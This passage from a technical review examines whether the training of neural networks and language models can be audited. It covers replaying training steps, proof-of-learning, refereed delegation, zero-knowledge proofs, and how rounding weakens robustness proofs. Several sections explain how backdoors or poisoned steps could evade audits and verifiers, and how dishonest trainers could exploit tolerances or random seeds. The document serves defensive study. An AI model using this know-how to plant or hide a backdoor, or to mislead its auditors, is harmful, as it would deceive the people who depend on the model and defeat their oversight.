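| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

Sampling works well against a developer who departed from the recipe throughout the run, but poorly against a single targeted change. Donaghy and colleagues note that an attacker may need only a few data points to insert a back door. A typical step contains 1,152 sequences of text, so a small set of poisoned examples could fit into one step, although it is unclear whether one step would be enough to create a lasting back door. The auditors would have to replay about 76,900 steps, or 95% of the run, to have a 95% chance of finding one altered step.

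Checking scattered steps takes extra computation because each replay has to start from a checkpoint. To check the 50th step after a checkpoint, an auditor first has to replay the 49 before it. Replaying whole intervals between checkpoints is more efficient. Ten intervals contain 1,000 steps and give the same 1.2% chance of finding one altered step as 1,000 steps chosen individually. But if the developer altered all 100 steps in a single interval, ten random intervals would find them only about 1.2% of the time, compared with 71% for the individually chosen steps.

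Anyone who relies on a collective audit depends on other people's reports for most of the steps. A dishonest participant could report a match without replaying the step, so each step needs several independent auditors, like the rebuilders of Debian packages.

### What a complete audit would leave open

Proving that a model was trained as declared would require successfully replaying every step, so Donaghy and colleagues are wrong to write that the final hash by itself "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". The replays would also depend on RepOps, a library they call proprietary. The researchers all work for Gensyn, which owns RepOps and has a commercial interest in demand for reproducible training.

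If RepOps contained a mistake or a deliberate alteration, the cluster and all the auditors would make the same faulty calculation, and their hashes would match. Thompson's compromised compiler has the same effect on people who rebuild a program with it. Wheeler's defence suggests a remedy, because bitwise reproducible arithmetic, unlike a prompt, has only one correct result. If Gensyn published every rule for ordering and rounding, another group could write its own library and compare the hashes. A match would be evidence about the library as well as the run.

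The audit also takes the declared data as given. Gensyn's training data contains about 332 million documents from four public collections, to which the team applied only three simple filters of its own. If someone had planted harmful text in one of those collections before Gensyn downloaded it, every step that used the text would still replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from the model, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be absolutely certain which biases may be present. An auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on, but would still have to find out what it learned from them.

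## Accepting a result that is only close to the expected one

An exact replay like OPEN-1B's either matches the original or doesn't, but most software and most training runs can't be replayed exactly. An honest repeat then differs from the original in the last digits, so whoever compares the two has to set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The check will reject honest work if the tolerance is too tight and accept errors if it is too loose.

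Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a short sum that illustrates the problem:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. One type of NVIDIA GPU returns 0.0020 and another returns 0, because rounding can discard the 0.001 if it is added to 65504 before the large numbers cancel. A faulty program might leave out the small products, and another might count them twice. A tester who expects 0.002 would judge the four results as follows.

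| Result | Where it comes from | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Honest GPU | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Honest GPU that loses the small products to rounding | Reject | Accept |
| 0 | Faulty program that leaves them out | Reject | Accept |
| 0.004 | Faulty program that counts them twice | Reject | Accept |

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the tolerance. No tolerance can separate the second row from the third, because the correct program and the faulty one return the same number. A different input can separate them: if the small products were 1 instead of 0.001, both GPUs should return 2, while the first faulty program would still return 0.

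### Kernels that language models write

Language models also write GPU kernels, and a kernel that passes its tests may end up in the software that trains the next model. KernelBench, a common benchmark for such kernels, compares each one with PyTorch's own operation on five random inputs of a single shape. An output x agrees with the reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ a + r × |y|

where a and r are usually both 0.01. If y is 1, the test accepts anything from 0.98 to 1.02. If y is 0.002, it accepts anything from about −0.008 to 0.012, including 0.

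*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) examines a test of this kind, using 15 correct kernels and nine with typical transcription errors. The test accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's own test varied the shapes, calculated the reference in 64 bits and used a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty attention kernel, this test gave the right verdicts on all five types of GPU used.

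One of the errors was in softmax, which turns scores (logits) into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. A kernel loads the scores in blocks and should fill any empty places with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, whose exponential is 1. If a block of four holds three scores of 0, each should get a probability of 1/3, but the faulty kernel gives each 1/4. With 256 scores there are no empty places, and the answer is correct. The kernel failed in 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases but in none of ten with regular shapes. A tighter tolerance would not have exposed the error at the regular shapes, because the output there was correct.

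Other errors changed the output by a constant factor. One version of GELU, a function used in many neural networks, lacked a factor of ½, so for an input of 1 it would return 1.68 instead of 0.84. Sarkar explains that such errors passed because they were smaller than the tolerance. KernelBench's usual tolerance of 0.01 would catch this one on inputs of ordinary size, so this part of the result depends on a looser tolerance. Because Sarkar planted the errors himself, the experiment identifies kinds of error that a weak test can miss, but not how often language models make them.

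Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 model-written kernels from a public collection whose own pipeline had already accepted them. Their verifier tries other shapes, extreme values and other number formats, and runs each kernel five times to check whether the output stays the same bit for bit. KernelBench's standard test accepted 2,472 of the kernels, and the verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Only 14 kernels failed the standard test and passed the verifier. With a tolerance for 32-bit numbers a hundred times tighter, at 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's test and failed the verifier.

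The most common defect, found in 868 kernels, was returning an ordinary number when the input contained an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the hardware's mark for an undefined result such as 0/0). PyTorch would have passed the infinity or NaN on, so the defect was not a matter of error size. During training, engineers usually take a NaN as a sign that something has gone wrong. A kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the fault, and training continues on bad values. Other kernels worked only for the tested shape, or kept a running total in 16 bits where the reference used 32.

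Whether a kernel that hides a NaN is broken depends on its use. Shah and Shrestha count it as broken because each kernel is supposed to replace a specific PyTorch operation. Without this criterion, the share of kernels with at least one defect falls from 62.1% to 42.9%, and the share that fails a criterion involving no tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. The researchers also examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, and judged 16 to be broken outright and eight to depend on the tolerance. They discarded the other seven as outside the scope of the test. Of the 213 kernels in a second collection, written in NVIDIA's CUDA language, only one returned wrong values on the varied inputs, although about a fifth had other defects, mostly that they couldn't handle new shapes. The figure of 1,487 is therefore better evidence of how little the standard test covers than of how many kernels would spoil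 a calculation.

In a companion paper that Shah and Shrestha describe, Sarkar also tried to set the tolerance more carefully by basing it on the errors that correct kernels make. The test then caught 2,034 of 2,467 faulty cases (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%). It still accepted the other 433, and it rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, where before it had rejected none.

Shah and Shrestha instead calculate the tolerance for a sum of N numbers from the way rounding errors accumulate:

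tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × (typical size of the numbers)

Here ε is the relative precision of the number format, about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers of size 1, the tolerance is about 0.00003, roughly 300 times tighter than 0.01. The formula uses a square root because rounding errors go up as often as down and mostly cancel. That assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but not for errors that someone chooses deliberately.

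Requiring determinism also makes kernel tests stricter. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a validator that rejects any kernel whose output varies between runs, which also exposes kernels whose threads don't wait for one another properly. The rule excludes kernels designed to let the order of addition vary, but only one of the 100 kernels in the paper's benchmark uses the floating-point atomic additions that cause this variation. In Shah and Shrestha's collection, 126 kernels, or about 5%, were measurably nondeterministic. A deterministic kernel still needs a tolerance if it adds in a different order from its reference.

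### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

An auditor who repeats part of a training run also has to decide how much difference to accept, even though the trainer may be trying to deceive them. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known method, proof-of-learning, in 2021.

1. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the data and settings used between them.
2. The auditor picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training up to the next one.
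3. The auditor measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's saved weights, and accepts the interval if the distance is below a threshold.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) explains that the auditor picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training usually changes them only a little at a time.

Rounding differences can grow during training, so long intervals between checkpoints need a loose threshold. Short intervals allow a tighter one, but the trainer has to store more checkpoints. Comparing every training step of GPT-2, a language model with only 117 million parameters, would require storing 2.78 GB per step, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024).

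Proof-of-training-data, by Choi and colleagues, relies on the tendency of models to slightly overfit the examples they have just seen, rather than on comparing weights. If a checkpoint does noticeably better on the examples the trainer lists for the preceding steps than on similar examples it has not yet trained on, the auditor takes this as evidence that the list is true. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always overfit in this way and that the method covers only supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer.

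Several research groups later showed that a dishonest trainer could pass proof-of-learning with a false record. The threshold has to tolerate rounding differences between honest runs, and a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. Arun and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind may suit only low-value tasks. Donaghy and colleagues add that both methods may fail to detect an inserted back door.

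Later methods are meant to work without a threshold on the weights. The table lists what each one shows and the conditions it requires.

| Method | What it shows | To whom | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | The declared recipe produced these weights | An auditor who repeats the run, and clients who trust that auditor | At least one auditor is honest, and results on different GPUs differ by less than a known limit |
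| Refereed comparison | Which of two conflicting results is wrong | A client who repeats one operation | At least one provider is honest, and honest providers get the same bits |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The declared recipe produced these weights | Anyone who checks the proof | The cryptography is secure |
| Signed record | Who made a statement about the run | Anyone with the signer's public key | The signer is honest and has kept the private key secret |
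| Hardware attestation | Which software ran on a genuine chip | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker | Nobody has extracted a signing key |

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues observe that two GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits, so they have the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after every layer. This normally removes the differences, except in values close to the point where rounding switches from down to up.

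In the following example, the coarser format can hold only whole numbers. The trainer records some of the rounding directions, and the auditor follows them.

| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Both round to the nearest | Trainer's record | Auditor's corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | "Down" | 2 |
| 3.0001 | 2.9999 | 3 and 3 | None | 3 |

In the second row, recording the rounding direction would cause an error. The trainer rounded down to 3, but an auditor who got 2.9999 and followed the record would round down to 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the value is far enough from the number it rounds to. The method still contains a tolerance, because it works only if the two GPUs' results for one layer never differ by more than a known limit. But this limit applies to one layer at a time, where differences between honest runs are tiny,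 and the finished weights have to match exactly.

The researchers tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They tried every pairing of trainer and auditor across three types of NVIDIA GPU. With the method, the trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly in every case. The weights diverged under ordinary training, and also when both parties rounded but kept no records.

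With this method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the larger problem. Each entry in the record is "down", "up" or "ignore", and five entries fit into one byte because 3^5 = 243 is less than 256. After further compression, the records took about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50. At that rate, training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its data, or roughly 78,000 steps, would produce about 7.5 terabytes of records. Nearly all of this is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

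If the final weights don't match, the trainer and auditor look for the first checkpoint at which they disagree. The trainer has already hashed all the checkpoints and repeatedly combined the hashes in pairs until a single hash remained. The two parties can work back down from that hash to find the first disagreement among 1,000 checkpoints in about ten comparisons. A judge then repeats only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint. The judge can also identify an auditor who raised a false alarm.

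A dishonest trainer could falsify rounding directions in the few places where the auditor follows them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little freedom to change the model, because the data and settings are fixed and changing the order of the data alters a model much more than rounding does. They leave a full analysis to later research.

Two of the three researchers, Srivastava and Boneh, also worked on Hawkeye, which aims to make the records unnecessary by simulating the GPU on an ordinary processor. The team used specially chosen inputs to work out the undocumented rounding of NVIDIA's tensor cores. In one test, two large products cancel and a third shrinks from run to run. The size at which the third product disappears from the result shows how many digits the hardware keeps. The resulting simulators matched the hardware bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications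 of 16 × 16 matrices. They cover three generations of NVIDIA GPU and three number formats.

With such a simulator, the trainer could use normal, fast kernels and would only have to tell the auditor which GPU it used. But Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulators into a complete model. They still need to do more reverse engineering on attention and on how some other operations put together a large multiplication. Simulation on an ordinary processor is also slow, but they consider this acceptable because an auditor needs to repeat a calculation only once.

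### Verde: narrowing a dispute to one operation

In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run. Verde is for a client who can't do that. The client gives the same training job to two or more providers and referees if their results differ. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. It gives the client the correct result as long as one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

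The referee first looks for the training step at which two providers began to disagree. In a run of 160,000 steps, each provider might send the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 8,000 steps. The providers repeat those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 400. Two more rounds narrow it to 20 steps and then to one. In total, each provider repeats less than 6% of the original training. With 100 checkpoints per round, that falls to about 1%, but the stored checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

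The same search continues inside the step. A training step is a network of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the providers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, and recalculates it. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. At least one provider must have got the operation wrong, and the recalculation shows which.

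If honest providers could differ in the last bit, this search would lead the referee to a harmless rounding difference. Verde therefore requires bitwise reproducible arithmetic, which Arun and colleagues built the RepOps library to provide. OPEN-1B later used the same library. They measured an overhead of about 60% for training a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on one GPU, so two providers together need about 3.2 times the compute of ordinary training. OPEN-1B's 16-bit slowdown was much larger, and two providers would need 18 to 24 times the compute. Arun and colleagues estimated that the total stays below ten times, which is therefore too optimistic for some large runs. Most of these researchers work for Gensyn, as do the makers of OPEN-1B.

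If all the providers are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their results. If they agree on the same false result in advance, the referee has no dispute to resolve.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. To use one for training, the trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the finished model, which, like hashes, fix the data and weights without disclosing them. The trainer then proves that running the declared algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model. Nobody else has to repeat the training, and checking the proof takes far less work than the training did.

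The proof can be short because the calculation becomes a set of equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If the checker picks one of p possible points at random, a false equation passes with probability at most d/p. For d = 3 and p = 10^19, that is less than one in 10^18.

These equations use whole numbers, so the check needs no tolerance. But neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, and encoding their rounding rules in the equations would take a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves statements about a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers. Anyone who applies the result to the original model must still assume that the two models behave almost identically.

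Producing the proofs is slow. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a program's execution takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For training that updates every weight, the largest published example appears to be a reduced version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues report that proving a single step took about 15 minutes. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images, compared with six seconds for their own method. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B would take about 843 days, for a network with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

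Proofs can cover larger models if training changes only a few weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning was done correctly, including the backward pass and the weight updates, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix contains about 26 million numbers, while two 5,120 × 8 matrices contain about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. Most of the 13 billion parameters are therefore not trained during fine-tuning, and the proof does not cover the original training that produced them.

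Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so they have the trainer prove the finished model's score on a set of test texts instead. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, because a trainer who knew them in advance could adapt the model to them. For the operations that the researchers measured, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

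The method shows nothing about how the trainer produced the model, although the paper's full title includes "proof of training". It would give the same result for a model trained on undeclared data, and it would detect a back door only if one of the auditor's texts happened to trigger it.

### Signed and hardware-attested records

A trainer can also sign a list of hashes of the data, software and checkpoints. This takes almost no effort and prevents the trainer from changing the list later without being noticed, but outsiders still have to trust the trainer.

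Hardware attestation replaces the signer with a chip. The software runs in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a hash of that software with a key stored inside the chip. Srivastava and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 offers such an environment, though using it reduces speed. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and they warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one.

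Attestation doesn't require anyone to repeat the run, so it works even if a repeat would give different bits. It is therefore the only method in the table, apart from an ordinary signature, that suits a normal nondeterministic training run without changing its arithmetic. But a model-written kernel that hides NaNs would still have a valid attestation.

A company that keeps its data or weights secret has even fewer options, because recorded rounding and refereed comparison both require other parties to have them. Srivastava and colleagues concede that for closed models, their scheme works only with auditors whom the company trusts with the weights. To convince the public without disclosing the data or the weights, a company would need a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation, and nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof for the full training of a large language model.

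## What an unrepeatable training run does to trust in a verified system

Developers can seldom repeat the training of a large model exactly, and they still have no practical way to prove afterwards how they trained a large language model. Whether this weakens a verification result depends on what the result covers. A proof about a neural network covers one set of weights, one property and one model of arithmetic.

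### What a proof about a network covers

Most proofs about neural networks concern classifiers, which assign an input such as an image to one of several classes. The usual property is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the class. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The network calculates a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains a fast way to prove robustness from these scores. Let m(x) be the margin, the lead of the winning class over a rival. From the weights, the verifier calculates a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. It certifies x if, for every rival,

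m(x) > L × ε

If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the winner keeps a lead of at least 0.5 everywhere within distance ε. Because L is a worst case for the whole network, the check also rejects some inputs at which the network is robust. Slower verifiers, called complete verifiers, are designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample.

A certificate of this kind shows that the class is stable, but the class may still be wrong. Each certificate covers one input, so certifying 9,000 test images proves nothing about the next image a user submits. L is calculated from the weights, so a network with different weights needs a new calculation. The networks are also small by current standards. Murray's smallest has 216,000 parameters, although he notes that other researchers have applied the method to models with a billion. Nobody has a comparable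 formula for proving that a language model never writes a subtle weakness into a program.

### Exact proofs and rounded calculations

The inequality assumes exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a proof false in practice. They trained two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photos, and for each took 32 images that a complete verifier had certified. Starting from these, they searched for pairs of images within the permitted distance of each other, where one was certified and the running network put the other in a different class. They repeated the search for five implementations of the same network that differ only in how they calculate one type of layer.

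| Implementation | Violations for digits (of 32) | Violations for photos (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd convolution (faster, less accurate) | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Each classifier's weights and verifier stayed the same throughout, but the search found violations of the proven property in half of the cases using the Winograd method and an eighth of those using GPU matrix multiplication. Jia and Rinard deliberately searched at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. They warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying a slightly larger distance than one claims, because the extra distance isn't guaranteed to be enough. They suggest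 instead that verifiers specify which implementations their results cover.

Even a single function can lose a property through rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks apply to their intermediate results. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. One way to account for rounding is to verify the network's program code, but Murray reports that the available tools for this can handle only small networks.

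An attacker who chooses the weights can make the gap much wider. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built versions of a digit classifier whose behaviour depends on rounding and the order of additions. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

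Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten found the back door in the easiest network, but none found it in the network that reacts to numerical precision or in the hardest of the networks that react to the order of addition. That hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still reject it, because nobody can list every order in which a complex system might add. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its results hold for the exact calculation, and practically sound if they hold for whatever the deployed network returns. They know of no verifier that is practically sound in environments where the order varies, and they don't propose one.

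### When the origin of the weights matters to a proof

These backdoored networks can't show how often rounding matters in an honestly trained network. Murray examined this for three ordinary image classifiers, using an existing verifier that calculates without rounding. He found counterexamples only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while the usual ε for these networks is between 0.141 and 0.3. At the usual ε, a search around every certified test image found no counterexamples.

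Murray then altered the weights so that the changes cancel out in exact arithmetic but magnify the rounding errors by a factor of about a million. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. He found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. For the other two altered networks, he refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

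A proof that ignores rounding is much better evidence about weights from an honest developer than about weights from a stranger. Knowing the history of the weights gives reason to believe that nobody chose them to exploit rounding errors, a possibility the proof doesn't rule out.

A proof that includes rounding doesn't need this help. Murray's own verifier certifies x only if

m(x) − L × ε − E_x − E_ε > 0

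where E_x limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ε limits the error at any other input within the distance. In the earlier example, errors of 0.1 each leave 0.3, so the verifier still certifies the input. Errors of 0.3 each would give −0.1, and it would refuse. In Murray's tests it rejected all the certificates he had refuted and certified nothing at the usual ε for the altered networks. It also certifies fewer images from honest ones.

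| Classifier | Correct and certified, ignoring rounding | Correct and certified, including 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% |
| Photos | 35.95% | 16.96% |

Extra measurements before deployment raised the last figure to 27.52%. Murray developed the supporting proofs with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT and checked them with the proof assistant Rocq. The Python program that runs the test is unverified, so it belongs to the trusted base.

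### Retraining, conversion and redeployment

The weights, the number format or the machine may change after a developer verifies a model. The table shows how far earlier results carry over.

| Change | Results that survive | Results to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the same recipe | The proof that the verifier is sound, and average scores approximately | All certificates, and all tests of particular answers |
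| Conversion to fewer bits | Certificates with more slack than a proven limit on the change | All other certificates, and all tests |
| Different hardware or software | Proofs whose assumptions about rounding and order still hold | All other proofs, and all tests |

Retraining produces new weights, so the old certificates no longer apply, and some will be false for the new model. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two image classifiers trained with the same recipe disagreed on more than one image in ten. If the new network classifies an image differently, a certificate for the old class is false for that network. Repeating the verification is quick for a network the size of Murray's photo classifier, which needs about 20 seconds of preparation and 6 milliseconds per image, so a laptop can recheck all 10,000 test images in about 80 seconds. Tests that need human judgement take much longer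 to repeat.

Developers rarely have to retrain a verified model to keep using it, because they can copy the finished weights exactly. Anything they have proved about those weights still holds even if the training run can't be repeated. The only consequence is that they can't get the same weights back by retraining if they lose the file.

Conversion to fewer bits rounds the weights and makes later calculations less precise. Murray mentions differential verification, which proves a bound on how far the outputs of a network and its converted copy can differ. Suppose the original keeps a lead of at least 0.5 everywhere within ε, and a proof shows that conversion changes each score by no more than 0.1. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.2, so the certificate still holds. But existing methods of this kind assume exact arithmetic in both networks, so the user still has to account separately for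 rounding during calculation.

Rounding makes verification much harder at low precision. When Murray ran the three classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, he found counterexamples at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009, several thousand times as far as in 32-bit arithmetic, and his verifier could certify nothing useful. Its error limits work only if the number of terms in each sum times the format's relative rounding error is well below 1. For the photo classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, that product is 1.5 in the 16-bit format Murray used. In bfloat16, which many language models use, it would reach 1 with only 256 terms. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects that certification would be possible again if the verifier modelled this.

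Converting a model to whole numbers can make verification easier. Jia and Rinard point out that if all weights and intermediate results are multiples of large enough fixed steps, rounding to the nearest multiple removes every difference between implementations. The verifier and the running network then calculate the same results. A converted model still needs a new proof, but that proof can hold on every machine.

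Moving a model to another machine does not change its weights or their hash. Murray's mathematical error limits hold for any order of addition, although the Rocq proof covers only one order. A certificate based on these limits should remain valid after a change of batch size or processor if the new machine also rounds every operation to the nearest 32-bit number. It may not remain valid on hardware that fuses operations or rounds differently. Tests are less portable than such proofs because they show only what happened on the machine that ran them.

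### Faults between the weights and the user

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how software around its Claude models degraded their answers in August and September 2025. The company runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. It attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, so comparing hashes of the weights would presumably not have revealed them.

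From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a message was misrouted, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server.

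In a separate fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault began with a mismatch in number formats. The models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the software could then pick different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around one effect of this mismatch since December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only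 for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. The results varied too much from run to run, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could examine. The company has since switched to the exact method for finding the most probable tokens and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

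Evaluating the weights on a healthy server would have been an unreliable way to predict the answers some customers received that August. Checks on generated programs would still have worked. For example, a compiler rejects a program with a syntax error whichever server generated it.

Researchers have proposed ways to connect a verified model more closely to its execution. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the same description of a network for running and verifying it, so users don't have to trust a conversion between two formats. *TAO* (2025) checks calculations on ordinary nondeterministic hardware. It accepts an operation's result if the result lies within a range based on rounding theory and measured errors, and it traces any dispute to a single operation. Large errors should fall outside the range, but an attacker might still exploit errors small enough to fall within it. The paper reports an attack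 study in support of its limits.

### An argument for distrust

Hatta writes that nobody can audit a model with a trillion parameters by reading it. The only available audit, in his view, is to verify that the declared inputs produce the declared model. Since large training runs usually can't be repeated exactly, someone might argue as follows:

1. People can trust a system only if they have inspected it or know its history.
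2. Nobody can fully inspect a large model.
3. The only way to check a model's history is to repeat its training.
4. Nobody can repeat the training of a large model.
5. Therefore nobody can trust a large model.

Hatta does not draw this conclusion. He wants developers to make training repeatable.

Trust can also rest on proofs instead of inspection or history. If a team checks a proof about every generated program, it doesn't matter what the model contains or who trained it. But this requires a specification, and most requests to a language model have none. An agent that sends messages or runs commands may also cause harm before anyone has checked what it did.

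Full inspection may also be unnecessary. A robustness certificate that accounts for rounding rules out every back door that works by changing the certified input by less than ε, even if an attacker trained the network. It is hard to extend such guarantees to other inputs and larger changes. McDanel considers direct inspection of a language model's weights infeasible for now, and theory suggests that it may always be infeasible for some models.

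### Back doors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can't detect this back door by measuring the classifier's accuracy.

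Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such back doors are possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions works for any classifier. Someone who can submit inputs but lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Further training does not necessarily remove the back door.

For certain simple training methods, they prove the stronger result that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't distinguish the altered classifier from a clean one with any feasible amount of computation. They leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide a back door this well in a language model.

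With such a back door, practically every input has a close neighbour in a different class, so a sound verifier would not certify the network. By the theorem, no fast verifier can distinguish the altered networks from clean ones produced by the same training method, so a fast, sound verifier would have to reject nearly all the clean ones too. Murray's results don't contradict this, because his image classifiers came from a training method designed to make certification possible. A buyer worried about this kind of back door could insist on such a method.

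### Checking a history without repeating it

Repeating a training run is one way to establish a model's history, but signed records, attestation by the chips and zero-knowledge proofs can also do so. Of these three alternatives, only signed records and attestation are practical for a large language model. Signed records require trust in the signer, and attestation requires trust in the chip maker.

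Records of the data and code may not be enough to rule out a back door. In the stronger construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The back door remains undetectable even if the trainer publishes those numbers, because nobody can feasibly distinguish them from properly drawn ones. An auditor who repeated the training with the published numbers would get exactly the same weights, including the back door.

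The record must therefore also show who chose the random numbers and how. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could draw them together. OPEN-1B calculates its random numbers from a seed with a fixed formula. This presumably gives a dishonest trainer much less freedom than if it could submit any list of numbers, though it could still try many seeds and keep the most useful one.

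These remedies work only if the client has already decided how to train the model. A client who also pays for expertise lets the trainer choose the data and the method, and a correctly executed run doesn't show that those choices were honest. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Hatta's requirements for repeatable training

OPEN-1B shows that outsiders can replay the training run of at least one language model. Hatta also cites Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. He concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. But this doesn't help with most existing large models, because nobody can add the missing records or a fixed order of addition to a finished run.

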